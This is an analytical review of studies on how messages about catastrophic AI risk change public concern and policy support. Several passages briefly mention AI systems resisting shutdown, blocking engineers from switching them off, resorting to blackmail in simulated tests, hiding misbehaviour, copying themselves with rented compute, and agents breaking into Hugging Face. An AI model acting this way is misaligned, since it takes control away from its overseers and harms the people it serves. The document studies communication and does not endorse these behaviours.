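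Expert opinion came last, although people who warn about AI often appeal to it. One commenter on the results suggested that this was probably because the text mentioned 5%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts say 5% has good reason to lower their estimate, so the result doesn't show that expert warnings fail in general. In focus groups in July 2026, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, and liberals found that argument fairly convincing, though how much people trust such speakers is a separate question from how strong the argument is.

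### Arguments that come with objections

In its first round, AI Impacts listed objections under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their risk estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still said they had found the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the objections, and estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds.

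If coin tosses decided the split, one as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur in only about one in eighty polls, so the fall is probably real. The cause is less certain because AI Impacts compared separate rounds of polling rather than randomly assigning people to read the objections or not. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways.

The reversal may have been reasonable, though a commenter called it embarrassing for humanity. Some of the objections are good, and a person who said 24% without much thought could sensibly say less after reading them. The result matters more for anyone hoping to raise concern with a leaflet or a short video. Outside a poll, people who come across an argument about AI risk soon get objections to it from a colleague or a newspaper column, so a test of the argument alone will overstate its effect in practice.

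The quality of the opposing case presumably matters too. Engagious also played its focus groups a script making the optimistic case for AI. Participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't accept that AI would solve the problem of its own energy demand. Promises like these don't address the argument for catastrophe, whereas each of AI Impacts' objections was to a particular step in it. Engagious gives no figures and had set out to find a message in favour of safety rules, so its verdict on the optimistic script deserves some caution.

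AI Impacts printed its objections without replies, and the commenter suggested adding a reply to each. The replies might cancel out the fall in risk estimates, or readers might simply favor whichever side they read last.

### The Harvard audience

The Harvard event of March 2026 included both objections and replies. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who had gathered counterarguments from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. Kestin asked, for example, whether chatbots might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have, since they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. Unlike AI Impacts' readers, this audience gave higher risk estimates after hearing the objections.

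About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 of them. Those who had heard little about the subject changed their answers the most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Same | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
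| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | –4 points |

(The numbers of people are worked out from published percentages.)

The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing at all. The totals imply that this person went up too.

Nine of the fifteen newcomers raised their estimates and none lowered them. If each of the nine had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of all nine going up would be 1 in 512, so random variation is a poor explanation. Their estimates rose by about 20 points on average, which is one step in the middle of the survey's scale.

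But without a control group, the rise could still have had another cause, such as a wish to please the speaker, so 1 in 512 is not the chance that the arguments made no difference. The sample is also so small that nine in fifteen is compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths, even for an audience of exactly this kind.

The newcomers were also already concerned. Their initial estimates were about as high as those of the rest of the audience, whose average of 50.5% was about twice the average in AI Impacts' polls. 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in July 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Colin would not have attended an evening talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event shows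 how people respond when they are already alarmed but new to the details, and he may respond quite differently.

It is odd that the well-informed didn't start with higher estimates. If hearing these arguments raises people's estimates permanently, those who had already heard many of them should have arrived with higher estimates than those who had heard few. Perhaps the newcomers who choose such an event are unusually worried. Or people's estimates may rise when they first hear the arguments, then fall because the effect fades or because they keep reading and find better objections. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but if estimates do fall for either reason, the newcomers' rise was partly temporary.

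The way the survey sorted people also has a weakness, because Kestin and Soares asked only after the event how much people had heard beforehand. Someone whom the arguments had surprised might well decide afterwards that they had known very little, while someone whose estimate hadn't changed might feel that they had heard it all before. Newcomers would then seem more likely to raise their estimates, even if actual knowledge made no difference. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this.

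The share of the audience who strongly agreed that the issue should be a global priority also rose, from 73% to 85%. So many people had agreed at the start that the survey could measure little beyond a strengthening of existing views.

### Why one small study reported 79%

By far the largest figure comes from a pilot study around the start of 2025 by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports giving 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. After about three minutes, 79% said the reading had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that people's concern is very easy to influence.

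In AI Impacts' main round, only 20% of readers raised their estimates after a similar text. Most of the difference from Wilson's result probably comes from how Wilson asked the question. AI Impacts and Kestin asked for estimates before and after the message. Wilson asked people only afterwards whether their views had changed, so anyone already worried about AI could tick "more concerned" even if the message had no effect on them. Similarly, Roy Moore's supporters told pollsters that the allegations against him made them "more likely" to support him.

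Graham and Coppock give another example of how badly this can mislead. They told Americans about Tony Cornish, a Republican state politician whom a Democratic colleague had accused of making inappropriate sexual comments. Most Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also ran a randomised experiment in which only some people read about the accusation. Contrary to what most people in each party had said, the accusation greatly reduced support for Cornish among Republicans but had almost no effect among Democrats, presumably because few of them would have voted for him anyway. *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects a few details of the paper but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

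Wilson's answer options were also skewed towards more concern. There was one option for being less concerned, one for no change, and three for being more concerned (slightly, moderately or much more), so a person who clicked at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time. The middle option, which people often choose when they have no strong view, was "slightly more concerned". Wilson scored the answers from –1 to 3, with no change as 0. The average for concern was 1.5, which is only 0.5 above the average that random clicking would produce.

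Twenty of the 100 participants were also Wilson's friends and family, some of whom had been hearing Wilson talk about AI risk for months. Of the 79 people who became more concerned, 27 said "slightly", which could describe a change too small to register on AI Impacts' buttons. The texts may still have had an effect, but Wilson had no control group, so the study can't show how large it was.

Since Wilson assigned the four texts at random, comparing them with one another is fairer. The texts, which Wilson reprints in an appendix, took quite different approaches:

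- A story about society gradually handing its affairs to AI systems that learn to hide their misbehaviour scored 1.88.
- A summary of experts' warnings scored 1.52.
- An analogy, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, scored 1.36. The child can't tell honest applicants from flatterers and schemers, just as people may be unable to tell which AI systems share their aims.
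- An explanation of why an AI system might take its goals too literally, and seek resources or resist being switched off in order to achieve them, scored 1.24.

With 25 readers for each text, differences this large would appear about 18% of the time even if all four worked equally well. The story also took over four minutes to read, compared with just over a minute and a half for the experts' warnings, so its readers may have had more to think about.

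Expert opinion came second in Wilson's study but last in AI Impacts' poll. The two results could both be right, since they tested different texts. Both texts mentioned a 5% chance of catastrophe, but Wilson's presented it as a cause for alarm, alongside famous names and a call to pause AI development. Wilson also never asked readers for a percentage, so they had no estimate of their own to lower.

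### People who already work on AI

If sceptics who work in AI mainly lack knowledge, a good explanation might change their minds. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's risk estimate.) Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", then read a short passage and rated the statements again.

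Field assigned the passages at random. They included a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general by the engineer Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk was the baseline. Afterwards, readers' views shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. The passages had similar effects, although readers rated Russell's the most plausible and convincing.

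This result is much less encouraging than Wilson's, but it doesn't show that readings have no effect on experts. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage. The final averages of two groups that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale to be statistically significant, though a smaller change could be significant if each person's answers were compared before and after. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part, and they may have had unusually firm opinions.

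Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be so, but concern can also lead to knowledge. The sample included people from an AI safety fellowship, who know the terms because they were worried enough to take up the subject. The reading experiment tested more directly whether knowledge leads to concern, and found little effect.

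The experts' comments suggest why. Some objected to particular steps in what they had read, especially predictions that extended a past trend into the future. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". People with detailed objections are unconvinced, in the sense used earlier, and a short passage that doesn't answer their objections gives them little reason to change their minds. At Harvard, too, experts changed their views less than newcomers did. Both groups of experts were small, but the results fit the idea that people who have already thought about a question are harder to persuade.

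### Randomised tests, and what lasts

The strongest evidence that a written message can change views of existential risk comes from experiments with news headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news stories in the same style. A control group saw no headlines.

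In the first experiment, people who had read the headlines rated AI's capability of causing existential risks 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points, the same as if one reader in four had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their ratings. On a ten-point version of the question, the difference was 0.31 points, but Hoes and Gilardi could not rule out chance after adjusting for the number of tests they ran.

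A small effect is therefore well supported, but it isn't quite an effect on risk estimates, because the question asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone who now thinks AI *could* end humanity may still doubt that it *will*. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that their question combined capability with likelihood, and asked about likelihood separately in later experiments. Their control group also read nothing, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the headlines' claims and how much from spending a minute thinking about AI and disaster.

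None of these studies reports surveying its participants again weeks later, and there may be no such follow-up for any message about existential risk from AI. This is a serious gap, because a later survey shows whether an effect lasts. It also helps to distinguish a real change of mind from politeness, since people have less reason to please a speaker they heard two months ago.

Research on other subjects suggests that much of the effect would disappear. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text message with either an AI system or a human persuader. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted about something non-political. Five to ten months later, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again. The human persuaders' effect had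 fallen from 7.3 points on a 100-point scale to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

The human persuaders therefore kept about 5% of their effect and the AI systems about 14%. If the average rise of six points at Harvard faded at the same rates, less than one point would be left by the following winter. The rise might fade more slowly than the effect of a three-minute text from a stranger, because people who go to a lecture may buy the book or talk to friends about it, and news about AI keeps reminding them of the subject. Changes in risk estimates may also fade differently from changes in policy opinions, since many people have never estimated the risk before and have no settled answer to return to.

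AI Impacts found an average rise of 1.3 points in risk estimates. Measuring an effect that small would take a far larger trial than any on risk estimates so far. If people's estimates typically differ from the average by about 25 points, a researcher would need about 5,800 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking everyone for an estimate beforehand would reduce that number, perhaps to around 2,000. If the effect then faded to a tenth of its original size, detecting it would take a hundred times as many people.

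## Fear, hope and stories about individual people

A writer can present the same argument about AI in different ways. For example, the argument might be that an AI system running a city's water supply could block engineers' attempts to switch it off. The writer could change the emotional tone, the feeling the text tends to produce, by ending on the danger or on the engineers' efforts to prevent it. Describing a nurse who fills buckets from a hospital's last working tap would make the text more vivid. The writer could also use anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it were a person, by saying that the system "wants" to stay on and "refuses" to obey.

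A writer can make any of these choices without changing the claim or how likely they think it is. But tone is hard to separate from content in practice. When a writer ends on the engineers' efforts, readers learn that those efforts exist, and some will reasonably think the danger is smaller as a result.

### Fear and hope

In about 2023 Johanna Roniger, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles on AI risk. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because somebody misused them or they got out of control. The fear article covered only the risks, while the hope article gave more attention to promising ways of reducing them. The mixed article moved from fear to hope.

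The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Participants rated the existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Readers of the fear article were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Among those readers, 9% chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group, or about 27 people and 6 people if the four groups were equal in size. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but more than nine in ten readers of the fear article still chose a rating below 7.

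Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for this. The hope article raised it slightly more than the others, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause on some AI development. A campaigner would therefore have some reason to choose the fear article to build support for a pause, but not for a regulator.

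To look for reasons, Roniger used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a message's effect passes through an intermediate step, such as a feeling. Suppose an article raises readers' fear by 1 point, and each extra point of fear goes with a risk rating 0.5 points higher. The estimated effect through fear is then 0.5 points. If readers also find the article half a point less credible, and each lost point of credibility goes with a rating 0.4 points lower, that takes away 0.2 points and leaves a net rise of 0.3. (These numbers are invented.)

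The real results followed the same pattern. The articles raised perceived risk mainly through fear, but readers found the fear article less credible, which cancelled part of its effect. The hope article's readers found it more credible and were more inclined to believe that regulation would work, which may explain why their support for a regulator was about as high as that of the fear article's readers. Fear still went with more support for both regulation and the pause. Hope went with less support for the pause, perhaps because people who feel that somebody is solving a problem see less need to stop.

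Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment it comes from, because Roniger randomly assigned the articles but could not assign readers' feelings. A reader who already thought AI was dangerous might feel more afraid while reading and also give a high risk rating, even if the fear didn't affect the rating. Likewise, people who already favour regulation may be more willing to say that it works.

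Roniger also wrote only one article for each tone, so the results can't separate the effect of fear from the effect of that particular article. In reply to a reader, Roniger agreed that the articles must have differed in other ways, and said this was why participants were asked what they had felt. A better test would use perhaps ten fearful articles and ten hopeful ones by several writers. Roniger also said that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses, that the statistical methods had been hard to choose, and that readers should treat the results with some caution.

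Research on vaccination gives some independent support for the finding about regulation. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a theory called the Extended Parallel Process Model, according to which a frightening message has different effects depending on whether people believe in the remedy. If they think that the remedy works and that they can carry it out, they deal with the danger. Otherwise they deal with their fear instead, by avoiding the message or playing down the threat. (A related idea, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* applies to AI, is that people avoid reminders of death.)

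The remedy for AI risk is harder to believe in than a vaccine. Colin could easily get a flu jab, but he can't regulate an AI company. He would have to believe that a government could do it and that his support would make some difference. *Defeatism as Disempowerment*, a 2026 forum essay, argues on similar grounds that people who warn about AI should avoid sounding as if catastrophe were inevitable, because defeatism discourages people from acting together. The theory makes that plausible, but Roniger's experiment didn't test a defeatist article, and its fear article raised support for regulation.

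Fear may also change what people say more than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a flipchart with a frightening message were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccination than people who saw one without it. Roniger's readers of the fear and hope articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it within six months, but these were also only intentions.

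### One victim or many

Around the same time, Ward, Noetel and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, tested whether people respond more to a story about one person. They wrote short stories, starting from ChatGPT drafts, about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and the other about the scale of the problem, with statistics. 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

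Concern rose after all the stories, but it rose more after those about an individual than after the statistical versions. The difference was very small, at 0.06 points, though one at least that large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time if the two versions worked equally well. With about 900 people reading each version, those figures imply a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation. If 100 readers of the statistical versions were ranked by concern, the typical reader of a victim story would be only four or five places above the middle.

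Participants found the victim stories more vivid, and vividness accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in concern in a mediation analysis by Ward and colleagues. The rest of the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Ward and colleagues also tested whether a story about one person made the risk feel more controllable, and found no sign that this mattered.

The most compelling story was a hypothetical one about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. The others came from news reports. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write about disasters that haven't happened, but the story may have been more compelling because a nerve agent is more frightening than faulty facial recognition. A true story about a nerve agent might have been even more compelling.

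Ward and colleagues see their result as an extension of the identifiable victim effect, in which people do more to save a particular person than an unknown one. Very little identification may be enough to produce the effect. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) reported that people cared more about a victim who had already been chosen, even when they learned nothing personal about the victim.

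Later researchers have often failed to reproduce the effect. For *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) ran two experiments with about 2,000 Americans, who read appeals from a fictional charity for women in poverty. Appeals that described one named woman and appeals that described many women did not differ significantly in their effects. Hart and colleagues point out that a well-known earlier experiment presented the individual victim with a photograph and a narrative, but the statistics as bullet points with no picture, which could have produced some of the earlier result. In the more recent experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a sick child made people feel more but mostly didn't make them willing to give more, and in one experiment it made them willing to give less.

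These findings don't directly contradict Ward and colleagues, who measured concern rather than donations. They matter more to campaigners who hope concern will turn into support for a law. Hart and colleagues review research in which Americans supported welfare policies more after seeing statistics on poverty than after reading a story about one poor person. In another experiment, people supported climate policies more after reading about many threatened polar bears than after reading about one. A possible reason is that a story about one person encourages readers to hold that person responsible. A story about a man who lost his savings to an AI-generated voice might make readers more worried about AI but also lead them to blame him for not hanging up.

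### A risk with no victims yet

Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so a writer who wants an identifiable victim has to invent one. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four possible causes of the effect: identified victims are vivid, they are certain to be in trouble, people judge their case after the disaster has begun, and they tend to make up a large share of the group in danger. A miner trapped alone in a shaft is everyone at risk in that shaft, whereas one future road death is a tiny fraction of all drivers. Extinction would meet the last condition because it would affect the whole group, but it is uncertain, lies in the future and is hard to picture. The research on charity therefore does not clearly predict whether a story with an invented victim would work.

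More direct evidence comes from two experiments on other risks that most people have never experienced. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story in which a disaster happens to them. It asks about their circumstances, writes an opening set in their own life and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. In one experiment, 894 Americans either used the system to write about a cyberattack on satellites, read an expert's story about one, or used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. In the other experiment, 1,007 people did the same for cuts to science funding, which in the AI-assisted version meant a 14-month wait to see a specialist.

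Writing the story made both risks feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.38 standard deviations for satellites and 0.36 for science funding. With a gap of that size, the typical writer would feel the risk to be closer than about 64 or 65 of every 100 readers would. Writing also raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading did, but support for science funding by only 0.16 more. Compared with irrelevant writing, the effect on support for science funding could have been due to chance.

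Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. The news had covered it about thirty times as much as satellite security, and people's political ideology predicted their views on it better. In both experiments, the stories tended to affect people who knew little about the subject more. Among those less familiar with science funding, writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert's story, while the effect among the rest was close to zero.

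In 2023 AI risk may have been more like satellite security, on which few people had settled views. After the warnings and incidents of 2026, it is probably closer to science funding. If so, a personal story might now make the risk feel closer to someone like Colin without changing what he wants the government to do. But Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't vary how settled people's views were, and neither experiment was about AI risk. They also measured opinions straight after the writing, so the effects may not have lasted.

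Their participants' complaints are a useful warning to anyone writing about AI catastrophe. The 14-month wait helped some people imagine the consequences of funding cuts, but others rejected the story because they thought the wait was unrealistic. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and readers would surely say the same about a story of extinction. Some people also became so absorbed in their own predicament that they paid less attention to the policy. Extinction is also harder to narrate. A person can easily describe queuing for cash after the satellites fail, but nobody would be left to describe everyday life after humanity has died out, so the story has to stop earlier and leave readers to infer the rest.

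One alternative is to start from something that has happened. Engagious found a narrative that was persuasive to both liberals and conservatives. It began with existing problems, moved to the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and only then turned to future catastrophe. The break-in had a real victim, though it was a company rather than an individual person.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

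Critics of anthropomorphic language argue that it leads people to overestimate AI systems or fear them for the wrong reasons. Calling a chatbot's false statement a "hallucination", for example, may suggest that the chatbot perceives things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes what people think of AI.

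Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no computer science background and randomly assigned each of them seven or eight pages taken from three published articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Netflix and Amazon. The researchers chose fairly neutral explanatory articles and edited each set into an anthropomorphic version and a plainer one, changing the verbs and who performs the action. In the anthropomorphic version an AI might be "crafting" content, while in the plainer one people use AI to "produce" it. People given the anthropomorphic version about language models read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while those given the plainer one read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

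A fifth group read an unedited set of texts that Hou and colleagues called the Doomsday packet. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had left Google to warn of the technology's dangers, and a report on simulated tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all. After they excluded people who did badly on a reading test, 815 participants remained, 97 of them in the Doomsday group.

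Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The table shows the average change on three of these subjects, on five-point scales.

| What people read | Fear of losing control | Confidence in safety testing | View of AI's effect on society |
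|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | –0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plainer | –0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | –0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plainer | –0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Doomsday packet | –0.14 | –0.32 | –0.40 |

(A positive number means more fear, more confidence or a more favourable view.)

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results for people's view of AI's effect on society were about eight times as likely if the wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the size the researchers considered plausible. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will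 match human teachers.

This is better evidence against moderate effects than against small ones. When Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis for language models and assumed that any effect would be half as large, the evidence clearly favoured no effect for only two of the thirteen outcomes, down from seven. People also encounter this kind of language for years, and a 38-minute survey can't measure the effect of that.

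The Doomsday packet made its readers less confident in safety testing and more negative about AI's effect on society. It also seems to have raised their fear of losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues called that result inconclusive because the readers' average fell slightly, but the questions before and after were different. Beforehand, people considered mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions. Afterwards they considered stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, presumably because the stronger statements were harder to agree with. It fell least in the Doomsday group, where the drop was about 0.2 points smaller than among people who had read about language models.

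Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. Their results fit that, but they compared styles only in neutral articles. They did not test two versions of the same warning, one saying that an AI "schemes" to avoid being switched off and the other describing the same behaviour in technical terms. Anthropomorphic wording might well matter more in such warnings, because readers are partly trying to judge whether the system has anything like a plan.

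### Vivid and accurate

A reader objected to Ward and colleagues' advice because he or she thought raising concern was the wrong goal. The researchers had suggested replacing a thought experiment in which somebody asks an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, because few people would see why that was dangerous. They thought a better example was that AI systems able to do human work could earn money and rent computers to run billions more copies of themselves. The reader replied that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical difficulty, not to frighten anyone. The reader supported vivid messages as long as they were technically valid, but argued that rising concern is a good sign only if people have also understood something true. One of the researchers accepted the point about the strawberry.

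Vivid detail can mislead even when every sentence is defensible. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the chance that it would involve a nerve agent is 20%, and the chance that the nerve agent would come from a hijacked laboratory is 10%. The hijacked-laboratory story then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.2%. A reader who finds it gripping may think it likely. Another may decide that laboratories are too secure for that and think this answers the whole argument, though it rules out only a fiftieth of the risk. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants did something similar when they rejected a scenario because of the 14-month wait.

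People can also use this method to promote false claims. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that somebody could use their system to make an invented risk feel personal to a chosen audience. They think the danger is smaller than with ready-made AI content because people write the stories themselves and can reject each suggestion, but whoever runs the system still chooses the scenario. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that vividness can go too far and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so for nuclear power. They say they are not judging whether more concern about AI would be good.

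A writer can avoid much of this and still be vivid. The hijacked laboratory can be one of several examples, alongside an estimate of how likely catastrophe is overall and a statement that nobody knows which route is most likely. That might weaken the story, and none of these experiments measured by how much. Removing anthropomorphic language seems to weaken a text less, since Hou and colleagues' readers responded in much the same way to versions with and without it. If that holds for warnings as well, a writer could replace "the AI wanted to survive" with a description of what the system did and lose very little.

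## Extinction or nearer harms: which subject to raise first

Some campaigners whose main worry is extinction talk to the public about something else. They start with jobs or children, hoping that people who care about those will end up supporting rules that also make a catastrophe less likely. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues made a detailed case for this in November 2025, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. It has four premises:

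1. Governments act on AI when the public ranks it high among important problems.
2. Messages about extinction do not make people rank it higher.
3. Messages about nearer harms do.
4. Concern about nearer harms leads to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

A campaigner could start with jobs even if extinction messages also worked, but would have less reason to. The case for starting with jobs depends more on the link between jobs and catastrophe. Without that link, a campaign about jobs could get everything it asked for without reducing the risk of extinction.

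### Whether attention brings policy

Trippenbach and colleagues cite cases from research on civil rights, climate policy and gun rights where campaigns put an issue on the political agenda. They also cite a count of nearly 300 American interest groups that have won some change in policy since 1945. These examples show that public pressure can change policy, but not how often it does, because a count of successful groups leaves out those that drew plenty of attention and achieved nothing.

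Some argue that insiders and lobbyists decide policy when the public isn't paying attention, and that this currently favours AI companies in the United States. This is plausible, but a lack of attention can also help people who want regulation. An official who wants a technical rule on testing may find it easier to introduce while nobody is campaigning about AI. Once an issue is prominent, politicians have more reason to prefer measures that voters will notice. Public attention therefore makes it more likely that governments will act, but it doesn't determine which policy they choose.

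Politicians may also ignore voters' existing demand for action on AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no message about AI, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, but political parties hardly mentioned the subject. Battiston and colleagues suggest that this is because parties look for issues that divide voters, and nobody yet knew who would gain or lose from AI. AI has since become more important to American voters, so parties may now gain more from raising it.

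### Eighteen messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues used the MaxDiff method to test 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

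In a simple version of the scoring, the researcher takes the number of times people chose a message as most compelling, subtracts the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and divides by the number of times they saw it. Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +0.15 |
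| Weapons | 15 | 30 | –0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | –0.35 |

(These numbers are invented.)

Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores add up to zero. Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all four would persuade people. The advantage over ratings is that respondents cannot call every message "very compelling".

In the real test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

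Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower a theme's average a lot. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without a message about an AI therapist, which did so poorly that it pulled the average below zero. A bad message could also have lowered the average for existential risk. However, messages about jobs and children did better than those on other themes in every style the researchers used, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

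The middling score for weapons suggests that people weren't simply rejecting large catastrophes. They may have found a familiar kind more compelling than an unfamiliar one. That would also fit AI Impacts' poll, where the argument about dangerous tools was among the most successful. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security at the time raised the weapons score.

### What a ranking leaves out

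A MaxDiff score measures a message only relative to the others tested. Suppose that in one country the jobs message would get 30 in every 100 people to sign a petition and the extinction message would get 20, while in another country the figures would be 3 and 2. The test could produce the same scores in both countries. It could also produce those scores if neither message got anyone to sign.

The same limitation applies when pollsters use the method to rank issues by importance, as in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026). An issue can rise in such a ranking because people care more about it or less about the others.

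Participants in the 18-message test also had to predict their own behaviour, which people do badly. Battiston and colleagues offered their respondents a choice of three real Change.org petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did. The messages that people say would move them to act may therefore differ from the ones that actually do.

Averages can also hide a committed minority. For example, an extinction message could make 5 people in 100 want to spend their weekends campaigning, while the other 95 find it absurd and rank it last. A jobs message that nearly everyone found reasonable, but that moved no one to act, would easily score higher on average. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved the people who already work on AI safety, but they regard those people as unusual. They probably are, but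 a small movement could still consist of such people.

The test also did not measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. Someone who already worries about the job market may pick the jobs message because they already agree with it. To the extent that people chose this way, campaigners can learn from the ranking what people cared about in October 2025, but little about what they could come to care about.

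### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why extinction messages might fail. They acknowledge that they took the reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

One possible explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, people who are thinking about dying become defensive, hold on to their existing beliefs and tend to dismiss the reminder. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention and then lose it. But the paper's best evidence of public interest in AI concerns teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots, which participants in its focus groups repeatedly brought up. In Roniger's experiment, too, a frightening article about AI catastrophe raised perceived risk more than a hopeful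 one did. Perhaps people avoid thinking about their own deaths but not other people's. That would reconcile the theory with this evidence, but it would need to be tested separately.

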